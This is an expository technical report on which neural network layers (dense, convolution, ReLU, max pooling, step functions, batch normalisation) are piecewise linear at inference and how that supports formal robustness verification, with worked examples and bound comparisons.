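# Which neural network layers are piecewise linear at inference, and what that allows formal analysis to prove

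## What "piecewise linear at inference" means

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each label the image might carry. It computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Formal verification tries to prove statements about this function for every input in some set, whereas testing checks only a sample. Many exact verification methods need the network to be piecewise linear. Roughly, this means that the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network follows a single linear formula on each. Whether a network qualifies depends on its layers and, for batch normalisation, on whether training is over.

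*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of layer, in which each unit computes σ(w · h + b). Here h is the vector from the previous layer, the entries of w are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the activation function. The most common activation function in the survey is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, u) for an input u. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the network's error on examples with known answers. Inference means running the network after training, when the weights and biases are constant and the network is a fixed function of its input. Verification papers also call this "test time" or "evaluation time". A proof applies to that fixed function, so it does not carry over if someone trains the network further.

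### Linear, affine and piecewise linear

A function is affine if it has the form f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. Strictly, it is linear only when b is zero. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, remark that authors sometimes use "linear" for both, and Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, note that their "continuous piecewise linear function" is "actually piecewise affine". Because the term "piecewise linear" is so well established, this report also uses it for piecewise affine functions.

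A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many inequalities of the form c · x ≤ d, and it may be unbounded. A function f is piecewise linear on a domain D if finitely many polyhedra P₁, …, Pₖ, called pieces, cover D, and each Pᵢ has a matrix Mᵢ and a vector bᵢ such that f(x) = Mᵢx + bᵢ everywhere in Pᵢ.

Because the inequalities permit equality, neighbouring pieces share their boundary, and their formulas must agree there. As Arora and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, this makes the function continuous. A threshold unit that returns 0 for u ≤ 0 and 1 for u > 0 is therefore not piecewise linear under this definition. Any closed piece that contains positive inputs arbitrarily close to zero also contains zero, where the piece's formula gives 1 but the unit returns 0.

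The absolute value |x| passes. Its pieces are x ≤ 0, with formula −x, and x ≥ 0, with formula x, and both formulas give 0 at the shared point. The square x² fails, and the proof by Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, takes a few lines. Suppose finitely many pieces covered the real line. At least one of them would contain two different points, p and q. An affine function takes, at the midpoint of p and q, the average of its values at the two ends, so

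((p + q)/2)² = (p² + q²)/2.

This rearranges to (p − q)² = 0, which forces p = q, a contradiction. The same argument works on any interval of nonzero length, however short.

Whether a function is piecewise linear depends on its domain, and some curved functions become piecewise linear on a smaller one. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of x₁² − x₂², which is not piecewise linear on the plane. It factors as (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so on the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 it equals x₁ + x₂, which is affine.

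If the definition allowed infinitely many pieces, every function would qualify, even x², because a single point is a polyhedron and every function is affine on a single point. Requiring finitely many pieces also rules out periodic functions such as an endless zigzag, although a zigzag on a bounded interval qualifies. The solvers used in verification commonly accept only finitely many variables, which Aleksandrov and Völlinger give as a practical reason for the restriction.

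The pieces need to be polyhedral because those solvers reason about linear inequalities. A function equal to 1 inside a disc and 0 outside uses only two affine formulas, yet no finite list of linear inequalities describes where each one applies. Continuous functions on the whole space automatically meet this requirement if they use finitely many affine formulas. Petersen and Zech require only that the function be continuous and agree at every point with one of finitely many affine functions g₁, …, gₙ. The places where two different g's coincide are hyperplanes, and these cut the space into finitely many polyhedral cells. Inside a cell no two of the g's are equal, so switching from one to another would require a jump. A continuous function must therefore follow a single formula throughout each cell, which makes the two definitions equivalent.

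The pieces are not unique. One can always cut a piece in two and keep the same formula on both halves, so infinitely many sets of polyhedra fit the definition, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes. The minimum number of pieces also depends on what counts as a piece. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) gives a function of two variables that needs at least five pieces if they must be open connected sets and only four if they may be closed connected sets. A stated number of "linear regions" therefore means little without a definition of the term. These choices do not affect whether a function is piecewise linear.

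### Checking one layer at a time

The operations that assemble layers into networks preserve piecewise linearity, so we can show that a network is piecewise linear by checking each layer separately.

Take a layer f with pieces Pᵢ and formulas Mᵢx + bᵢ, followed by a layer g with pieces Qⱼ and formulas Nⱼy + cⱼ. Consider the inputs x that lie in Pᵢ and that f sends into Qⱼ. Lying in Pᵢ is a finite list of linear inequalities on x. Landing in Qⱼ is a list Ay ≤ d with y = Mᵢx + bᵢ, and substituting for y gives (AMᵢ)x ≤ d − Abᵢ, which is again a finite list of linear inequalities on x. The inputs that satisfy both lists form a polyhedron, and on it

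g(f(x)) = (NⱼMᵢ)x + (Nⱼbᵢ + cⱼ).

That formula is affine. Every input lies in at least one of these polyhedra, and there are at most k × m of them if f has k pieces and g has m, so the composition is piecewise linear.

Networks also branch and rejoin. If f and g are piecewise linear functions of the same input, so is their concatenation, which stacks their outputs into one longer vector. Wherever a piece of f overlaps a piece of g, both are affine, and so is the stack. Sums and maxima are also piecewise linear because each is a concatenation followed by a piecewise linear map. The map from (u, v) to u + v is affine, and the map from (u, v) to max(u, v) has two affine pieces, u ≥ v and v ≥ u. Multiplication is not piecewise linear, since setting u = v turns the product uv into u², which is not piecewise linear.

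The argument is elementary, and Aleksandrov and Völlinger proved its composition and concatenation steps in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every inference is valid. They used these steps to build a verified translation from a feedforward network with piecewise linear activations to a single piecewise linear function. ReLU is the activation they constructed in full, and they leave pooling layers, which they describe as more laborious, for later. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any network whose layers form a graph without loops, including networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

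The bound of k × m pieces per composition allows the number of pieces to grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a network on the interval [0, 1] with four ReLUs in each layer, in which every extra layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. With ten layers, it has forty units and 4¹⁰ pieces, a little over a million. The composition argument guarantees that a finite description exists, but there may be too many pieces to write down.

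If every layer is piecewise linear, so is the network, but a network can be piecewise linear as a whole even if some of its layers are not. For example, squaring a number x and then taking the square root gives |x|, which is piecewise linear although neither step is. Even when a network's output is not piecewise linear, it may be possible to remove the curved layer without changing the answer to the question being asked. Many classifiers end with softmax, a curved function that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label with the largest score also has the largest probability, and Huchette and colleagues show that the inputs assigned to each label still form a union of polyhedra. An analysis of which label wins can therefore drop the softmax and use the rest of the network.

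### Where the claim comes from

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, presented a verifier for networks of ReLU and max pooling units. A max pooling unit returns the largest value in a group of inputs. In November of the same year, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, defined a piecewise linear network as one whose input domain decomposes into polyhedra on each of which the network is linear. The definition does not state that the number of polyhedra is finite, so the reader has to assume it. The claim that batch normalisation preserves piecewise linearity also goes back to that paper. The follow-up paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), repeats the definition, excludes the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and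 adds that "Batch-Normalization or Dropout also preserve piecewise linearity at test-time." Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit using a mean and a variance, while dropout switches off randomly chosen units only during training.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, need the same property for their verifier and call it "not a particularly restrictive requirement". Their list includes fully connected, convolution and average-pooling layers, ReLU and max pooling. They credit Bunel and colleagues with the observation about batch normalisation and dropout, and add the shortcut connections of residual networks themselves. Sotoudeh and Thakur make the condition explicit by describing batch normalisation as normalising each component "given a fixed mean and variance". In their appendix, they say only that it and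 four other layer types are well known to be piecewise linear. Duan and colleagues (2025) state the condition only as an adjective, listing "inference-time BN" among their affine modules.

All of these phrasings express the same requirement, that the mean and variance be constants that do not depend on the input. Each unit then has a fixed scaling and shift, which is an affine map that can be absorbed into a neighbouring layer. "Test time" is shorthand for this requirement, and it is accurate only if the software uses stored constants when it runs the network.

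Tjeng and colleagues' remark that the requirement is not restrictive was fair for the feedforward image classifiers they were writing about. Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The remark is a poor guide to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they apply softmax in the middle of the network, where one cannot simply drop it.

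### What there is to prove

A piecewise linear network is only half of a verification problem. The other half is a specification, a statement that for every input in a given set the output satisfies a given condition. The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and correct label λ, and let the network give label j the score fⱼ. For a chosen tolerance ε, the specification reads:

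for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 at every pixel i, f_λ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other label j.

The condition holds if the image's label still scores higher than every other label after any change of at most ε per pixel. A permitted image x′ that breaks the condition is a counterexample, usually called an adversarial example in this literature. The permitted images form a polyhedron, and the condition on the scores is a list of linear inequalities, so both suit the analysis of a piecewise linear network. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of this one image at this ε, so every other image needs a separate proof.

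Specifications can also cover things other than images. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider a network that controls a motor balancing a pendulum upright, and ask whether the pendulum can dip below the horizontal within a set number of time steps from any valid starting position and speed.

### A running example

The examples from here on use a network small enough to work through by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. They pass through a dense (fully connected) layer with two units, then batch normalisation, then ReLUs, and the network outputs the larger of the two resulting values. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean, divides by the square root of the sum of a stored variance and a small constant epsilon, multiplies by a scale and adds a shift. Unit 1 has mean 1, variance plus epsilon equal to 4, scale 4 and shift 1. Unit 2 has mean 1, variance plus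 epsilon equal to 0.25, scale 1 and shift 0.

| Stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ | y₂ = x₁ + x₂ |
| Batch normalisation | z₁ = 4 · (y₁ − 1)/√4 + 1 | z₂ = 1 · (y₂ − 1)/√0.25 + 0 |
| ReLU | r₁ = max(0, z₁) | r₂ = max(0, z₂) |
| Output | max(r₁, r₂) | |

For instance, the input (1, 0.5) gives y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the output is 2.

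Every layer passes the check. The first two are affine, with one piece each. The pair of ReLUs has four pieces, one for each combination of signs, and the maximum has two. By the composition argument, the whole network has at most eight pieces.

The specification to prove is that the output never exceeds 3, meaning max(r₁, r₂) ≤ 3 for every (x₁, x₂) in the unit square. Testing individual inputs can settle this only if the claim is false and one of them violates it. The input (0.9, 0.1) gives 2.4, which is closer to the limit than the first attempt, but infinitely many points remain untested.

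## Dot products, convolutions, ReLU and max pooling

A dense layer computes Wx + b with constant W and b, so it is affine. Each output is the dot product of the input with one row of W, plus a bias. In the running example, the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the biases are zero. Several layers that look different perform the same computation with a special choice of W.

### Layers that are affine outright

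A convolution slides a short list of weights, called the kernel, along the input and takes a dot product at each position. With four inputs and the kernel (1, −2, 1), the first output is x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and the second is x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄. The layer therefore multiplies its input by the matrix

```
1  −2   1   0
0   1  −2   1
```

For example, the input (3, 1, 4, 1) gives 5 and −6. Zero padding places a zero at each end of the input so that the output has the same length. This adds the row (−2, 1, 0, 0) at the top of the matrix and the row (0, 0, 1, −2) at the bottom. A stride of 2 keeps every other row.

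A convolution is also a matrix multiplication once the image's pixels are listed in one long vector. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a padded image of 28 × 28 pixels, the matrix has 784 rows and 784 columns. Each row has at most nine nonzero entries, all taken from the same nine kernel weights. Software rarely builds this matrix, but the layer is affine because the matrix exists. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers treats convolutional layers as linear units with shared weights and gives them no special rules.

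Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, write average pooling as a matrix too. It replaces each window by its mean, so a 2 × 2 window gives a row with four entries of 1/4. The remaining cases follow from their definitions:

- Flattening only renumbers the entries.
- Padding with a constant adds to the bias, and padding by reflection copies entries.
- Concatenation stacks one matrix on another.
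- Upsampling by a fixed factor copies pixels or averages them with fixed weights. "Bilinear" upsampling is linear in the pixel values despite its name, because its weights depend only on the pixels' positions.
- A skip connection around an affine layer gives x + (Wx + b) = (W + I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix. If the skipped part contains a ReLU, the sum is piecewise linear but not affine.

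At inference, dropout normally leaves activations unchanged or scales them by a constant, and both operations are affine. Monte Carlo dropout instead switches off a new random set of units, called a mask, for each inference run and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty, so the network is no longer a fixed function of its input. With 20 fixed masks, for example, each mask gives a piecewise linear network, and the average of the 20 outputs is also piecewise linear. A proof about that average covers only those masks. The variance of the outputs is not piecewise linear even with fixed masks, because it involves squares.

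Affine layers are also easy to bound. Many verifiers bound each activation from above and below by affine functions of the network's input, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that such bounds propagate exactly through affine and convolutional layers. Plain interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit, can lose precision even in these layers. Suppose one layer copies an input x from [0, 1] into two units and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

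### When a dot product is not linear

The dot product w · x is linear in x if w is constant. If both vectors depend on the network's input, the product is bilinear, meaning linear in each vector separately but not in both together.

The simplest case is x · x, which is neither affine nor piecewise linear. It equals 5 at (1, 2) and 45 at (3, 6). An affine function with those values would equal 25 at the midpoint (2, 4), but x · x equals 20. Along the line x = t(1, 2), x · x equals 5t², which no finite set of affine pieces can reproduce.

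Transformers compute products of this kind in every attention layer. Each token, a word or part of a word, has a vector of activations. One constant matrix turns that vector into a query and another turns it into a key, and both of these steps are linear. The layer then scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Suppose each token has a single activation, the first token's query is 2x₁ and the second token's key is 3x₂. The score is 6x₁x₂. If both activations equal t, it is 6t², which gives 0, 6 and 24 at t = 0, 1 and 2, whereas an affine function with the same end values would give 12 in the middle. The query and key matrices are constant, but the product comes after them, and neither of its sides is constant. (Attention then applies softmax to the scores, which is curved as well.)

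A product in a network preserves piecewise linearity if one factor is constant over every input the specification allows. For example, if the specification lets only the first token vary, the first attention layer's score between the two tokens, 6x₁x₂, is affine in x₁, but the first token's score with itself is still quadratic. In later layers, the second token's activations usually depend on the first token too, so both factors vary.

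Gates are usually not piecewise linear, because they multiply one activation by another, typically a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Some recurrent networks multiply sigmoid(x) by tanh(y), and *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) approximates that product as a function of two variables. Even when both factors are piecewise linear, their product can be curved. The hard swish activation, for example, multiplies u by (u + 3)/6 clipped to between 0 and 1, so between −3 and 3 it equals the quadratic u(u + 3)/6.

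A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel of an image, feeds the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by one of the network's outputs. The averaging is affine, but the block is not piecewise linear because the final step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. The layer would be affine if each channel's multiplier were fixed after training. A convolution is also not piecewise linear if another part of the network computes its kernel from the input. For example, a kernel weight equal to x₁, applied to x₂, puts the term x₁x₂ in the output.

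### Piecewise linear activations

A network built only from affine layers is equivalent to a single affine map, so useful networks also have nonlinear layers between them. The common piecewise linear choices for these layers can all be built from ReLU and affine steps.

| Unit | Output | Pieces | Written with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 or u, whichever is larger | 2 | ReLU(u) |
| Leaky ReLU, slope η between 0 and 1 | u if u ≥ 0, otherwise ηu | 2 | ηu + (1 − η) ReLU(u) |
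| Absolute value | u or −u, whichever is larger | 2 | ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) |
| Clipping to [p, q] | p below p, u in between, q above q | 3 | p + ReLU(u − p) − ReLU(u − q) |
| Maxout with two inputs | u or v, whichever is larger | 2 | u + ReLU(v − u) |

Hard tanh clips its input to [−1, 1], and a hard sigmoid applies an affine rescaling and then clips to [0, 1]. Maxout takes the maximum of two or more affine functions of the previous layer. A leaky ReLU is piecewise linear even if its slope is learned in training, because the slope is constant at inference.

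ReLU can also be written using an absolute value, as ReLU(u) = (u + |u|)/2. *SART* (2026) similarly rewrites ReLUs as absolute values to reduce the number of yes-or-no variables in an exact verification problem, which normally has one for each undecided ReLU.

One way to analyse these units exactly is to follow the set of possible activations through the network and split it wherever a unit changes formula. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) split the set in two at a leaky ReLU and in three at a clipping unit, drop any empty parts, and apply the corresponding affine map to each of the others. The number of parts can still grow exponentially with the number of units, so verifiers often use a relaxation instead.

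The usual relaxation of a ReLU is a triangle. Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output r. The true behaviour is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −3 and u = 3, the triangle allows r to be anything from 0 to 1.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is affine and needs no relaxation.

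### Max pooling and its reduction to ReLU

Max pooling over a 2 × 2 window with values a, b, c and d has four pieces, one for each value that can be the largest. On the first piece, a ≥ b, a ≥ c and a ≥ d, and the output is a. The other three follow the same pattern. Where two values tie for the largest, their pieces overlap and give the same output, so the function is continuous.

Each unit in a layer multiplies the number of possible linear pieces. Ehlers tested a small digit classifier with 48 max pooling units of 16 inputs each, followed by 18 ReLUs. That makes 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations of winners and ReLU states. The paper prints the total as 2¹⁶², which does not match its own formula. Many of these combinations may be impossible for any input, but a verifier has to rule them out.

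The maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If b ≤ a, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is a. If b > a, it returns b − a and the result is b. A 2 × 2 window takes three such steps, arranged like a knockout tournament:

m₁ = a + ReLU(b − a)
m₂ = c + ReLU(d − c)
output = m₁ + ReLU(m₂ − m₁)

With a = 3, b = 5, c = 1 and d = 4, the first two steps give 5 and 4, and the last gives 5 + ReLU(−1) = 5. A window of n inputs takes n − 1 steps.

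Max pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs, so a tool that accepts only ReLUs can handle it. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* did this to run Reluplex, an early verifier that didn't support max pooling, on networks that used it. The paper computed each maximum by repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs, using max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a known lower bound on b. Because b ≥ l, the second ReLU always outputs b − l. It is included only to carry b through a layer in which every unit is a ReLU.

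A tournament of pairwise maxima over eight inputs has three rounds, so it needs three layers of ReLUs. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) studies shallower constructions, but its tables contain hundreds of terms with coefficients such as 1559/100800. The tournament is much simpler to use when preparing a network for a verifier.

The rewriting adds cases, because three ReLUs have eight on-off combinations, while the maximum can come from only four inputs in the window. If a is the maximum, for instance, one ReLU is still on or off depending on whether c or d is larger, although this doesn't affect the output.

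### Why an exact rewriting can loosen the bounds

The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately may prove less about it. In the running example, as the inputs cover the unit square, the dense layer's output y₁ ranges over [−1, 2] and y₂ over [0, 2]. Batch normalisation turns these into z₁ = 2y₁ − 1, which ranges over [−3, 3], and z₂ = 2y₂ − 2, which ranges over [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, r₁ lies in [0, 3] and r₂ in [0, 2]. The larger of the two cannot exceed 3, so for this small network the ranges alone are enough to prove the specification.

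Now write the output as r₁ + ReLU(r₂ − r₁). The difference r₂ − r₁ lies in [−3, 2], and the sloping side of the triangle bounds its ReLU by 0.4(r₂ − r₁ + 3). The output is then at most

0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 1.2,

which reaches 3.8 at r₁ = 3, r₂ = 2. That is too high to prove the specification. At that point the difference is −1 and the ReLU really returns 0, but the triangle allows it to return 0.8 on top of an r₁ that is already at its maximum.

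A complete verifier can recover by splitting on the sign of r₂ − r₁. If the difference is negative or zero, the output is r₁, which is at most 3, and if it is positive, the output is r₂, which is at most 2. The rewriting therefore adds work but does not change the final answer.

The same kind of slack appears whenever a relaxation bounds a ReLU's output using only its input value, without the variables that value was computed from. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square. At (1, 0) the ReLU returns 0, but the usual relaxation allows r to be as high as 0.25. The inequality r ≤ 0.5x₂ holds everywhere on the square, and adding it forces r to be 0 at that point. The paper derives stronger constraints of this type for ReLUs and for maxima, including max pooling.

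*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact output ranges on every box of inputs under the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, so looser ones cannot do better. The result is surprising because the exact range of a maximum over a box is trivial to compute. Relaxing several units jointly is one way to avoid this limit. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) takes this approach, with ReLU and absolute value as its worked examples.

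In practice, a verifier can rewrite max pooling as ReLUs and still produce better bounds than verifiers that do not. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns max pooling into successive ReLUs but computes the range of each running maximum directly, from the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound so far. In the most favourable setting reported, it verified 98% of cases, compared with 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for DeepZ, three established verifiers. It was also up to 40 times as fast as PRIMA, which needed six and a half days for 100 images on one of the larger networks. These results compare whole verifiers, so they do not isolate the effect of the rewriting.

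### Bounding a maximum directly

A ReLU has one input, so its graph lies in a plane and the triangle is an obvious relaxation. A maximum has several inputs, and a linear bound on it needs a slope for each. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reported that there was still "no agreed-upon 'standard' relaxation" for it. The maximum is easy to handle when the lower bound of one input exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, because it then always equals that input and is affine.

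Ehlers built native support for max pooling into the verifier Planet in 2017, to avoid encoding each unit as many ReLUs. Planet's search chooses a winner for each max pooling unit just as it chooses on or off for each ReLU. Until it has chosen, it uses linear constraints. The output must be at least as large as every input, and if input cᵢ has lower bound lᵢ, then

output ≤ (sum of the cᵢ) − (sum of the lᵢ) + (largest lᵢ).

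In the running example, both lower bounds are 0, so the constraint is output ≤ r₁ + r₂. These constraints, which Ehlers calls the tightest possible, are the tightest only if one ignores the inputs' upper bounds. At r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 2, the constraint allows an output of 5.

On the digit classifier with 48 max pooling units, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing pixels by up to 8% of the brightness range could not make the classifier label a certain image of a 3 as a 4. The pixels nearest the border had to stay the same. With a limit of 12%, Planet had no answer after four hours.

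Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a different upper bound in a method called MaxLin. Let input i have the highest upper bound, uᵢ, and let uⱼ be the second highest. Unless input i always wins, MaxLin uses

output ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the running example, the upper bound is 2 + r₁/3. MaxLin's lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint, which here is r₁.

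| Upper bound on max(r₁, r₂) | At r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0 | At r₁ = 3, r₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 3 |
| Ehlers: r₁ + r₂ | 0 | 5 |
| MaxLin: 2 + r₁/3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rewriting with ReLU: 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Using the first two formulas together gives the tightest upper bound that the ranges of r₁ and r₂ allow. The bound from the rewriting is a weighted average of their two bounds, with weights 0.4 and 0.6, so it is never lower than the smaller one.

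MaxLin keeps a single upper bound because the verifiers it plugs into pass one linear upper bound per unit back through the network. It minimises the slack of that bound across a ReLU layer and the max pooling layer after it combined, whereas an earlier method, Ti-Lin, minimised the slack for the max pooling unit alone.

To test this, Xiao and colleagues changed only the max pooling bounds in a verifier. For each image they searched for the largest perturbation the verifier could certify, then averaged over ten images for most networks. On a five-layer network for MNIST digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the average certified change per pixel was 0.0129 with the bounds of an older tool, CNN-Cert, 0.0182 with Ti-Lin's and 0.0271 with MaxLin's. MaxLin's gains on this network were the largest, at 111% over CNN-Cert and 49% over Ti-Lin. On a much bigger network for Tiny ImageNet,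 a set of small colour photographs, its gain over Ti-Lin was only 2% to 4%.

In a second verifier, MaxLin's certified perturbations were 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's. They were also larger than 3DCertify's on ten of eleven networks and 1.4% smaller on the other, which used sigmoid activations. MaxLin ran up to five times as fast as 3DCertify. Ten images is a small sample for judging differences of a few percent, though Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that averages over 10 and 1,000 images are similar. The large gains are less likely to be due to chance, and they come entirely from a better choice of bound for one type of layer.

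### Sign, rounding and other steps

The sign function returns −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, and rounding returns the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Both are constant between jumps, but the jumps mean that neither is piecewise linear under the definition used here, as with the threshold unit earlier. These functions matter because they reduce the computation needed to run a network. Binarised networks restrict weights and activations to −1 and +1, and quantised networks round them to a small number of levels.

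Splitting into cases still works for step functions. Antal and colleagues cut the set of activations at a step's threshold and assign each part its constant output. The composition argument also holds if the conditions defining the pieces can include strict inequalities such as u < 0. A gate can count as piecewise linear in this looser sense if one factor is a step that takes only the values 0 and 1, because the product is then affine on either side of the threshold, although it may jump there.

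Linear and integer programming solvers can express conditions such as u ≤ 0 but not u < 0. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) therefore lets a unit take either value at a jump. Consider a step that returns 0 for u ≤ 0 and 1 for u > 0, with the specification that the output is 0 for every u in [−1, 0]. The specification is true, but the encoding also allows an output of 1 at u = 0, so the solver can report a violation. Proofs are still sound because the encoding includes every real behaviour. It also includes a few extra ones, so a reported counterexample may be false, and one should check it by running it through the actual network.

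The encoding must also match what the software does at the jump. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) defines the sign of x as x/|x|, which is undefined at zero. The sum in a binarised unit can easily be zero, for example when its inputs are +1 and −1, and an implementation still has to return a value. Rounding has the same problem at ties, since some software rounds 2.5 to 2 and some rounds it to 3.

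In a binarised network with whole-number biases, every sum u is an integer, so the strict inequality "u < 0" is equivalent to "u ≤ −1", which a solver accepts. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) similarly rounds each unit's threshold to an odd integer and compares it with a sum that is always even, so the two are never equal.

Binarised networks also allow some analyses that are infeasible for more general networks. Each unit takes only two values, so verification becomes a problem in Boolean logic. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing methods can check quantitative specifications for these networks, such as a limit on the share of inputs that may violate a condition. It also develops certification alongside its solver so that users don't have to trust the solver's answers, citing repeated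 wrong answers from tools in the annual verification competitions.

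## Batch normalisation in training and at inference

Batch normalisation is affine only if its mean and variance are constants. They normally are at inference, but in training they depend on the inputs.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to speed up training. Their image classifier originally needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalisation and several related changes, including a higher learning rate, it needed 2.1 million. For a unit with input x, the layer computes

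y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over some set of examples, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are parameters that the network learns along with its weights.

After a dense layer, each unit has its own μ, σ², γ and β. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over the m examples in the current batch, the group of examples used in one training step. After a convolution, all the positions in a channel (the outputs of one kernel) share one μ, σ², γ and β. If a channel has p × q positions, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of all m × p × q values during training. For 32 images and 28 × 28 positions, that is 25,088 values per channel.

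### Training: each output depends on the whole batch

A batch of two examples is enough to show the problem. Let a unit take the value a on one and b on the other, and write t = (a − b)/2. The values lie t above and t below their mean, so the variance is t². With γ = 1 and β = 0, the output for a is

t/√(t² + ε),

and the output for b is its negative.

With ε = 0.01, the output t/√(t² + ε) is 0 at t = 0, 0.707 at t = 0.1 and 0.894 at t = 0.2. It is not affine, because an affine function that is 0 at t = 0 would double between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2. It is not piecewise linear either, because its second derivative, −3εt/(t² + ε)^(5/2), is zero only at t = 0, so no section of the graph is straight.

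In training, batch normalisation of two values, a and b, maps a to t/√(t² + ε), where t = (a − b)/2. The output for a therefore depends on b. With ε = 0.01 and a = 1, it is 0.707 when b = 0.8 and −0.707 when b = 1.2. Even if b is held constant, the output still follows a curve as a changes, because t changes with a. A smaller ε makes the curve steeper near t = 0 but doesn't make it piecewise linear. With ε = 0.00001, the output is already 0.9995 at t = 0.1, so it indicates little more than which of the two values is larger.

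In a larger batch, each example has less influence on the statistics. Suppose the other m − 1 examples have values with mean 0 and variance 1, and ignore ε. Adding an example with value x gives the batch a mean of x/m and a variance of (m − 1)(m + x²)/m². The output for the added example is then

x√(m − 1)/√(m + x²).

| Batch size | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
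| 32 | 1.86 | 3.21 |
| 256 | 1.98 | 3.87 |
| Constant mean 0 and variance 1 | 2 | 4 |

The outputs approach those of an affine layer as the batch grows, but the function is curved at every finite batch size. However large x is, the output also stays below √(m − 1), which is about 5.6 for a batch of 32. The same dependence on batch size appears in the gradient that Ioffe and Szegedy derive for training, where the terms for an example's effect on the mean and variance carry a factor of 1/m. Averaging over many positions in a convolutional layer does not remove this dependence, because each image still supplies 1/m of the values.

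During training, an example's normalisation depends less on the other examples in its batch when the batch is large. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) shows that the variance of the batch mean is inversely proportional to the batch size, so increasing the batch from 16 examples to 256 reduces the mean's typical error to a quarter. The paper also plots the decision boundary of a small two-class classifier repeatedly, changing only the batch that supplies the statistics. The boundary still moves with batches of 256, but much less than with batches of 16.

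### Inference: the statistics are constants

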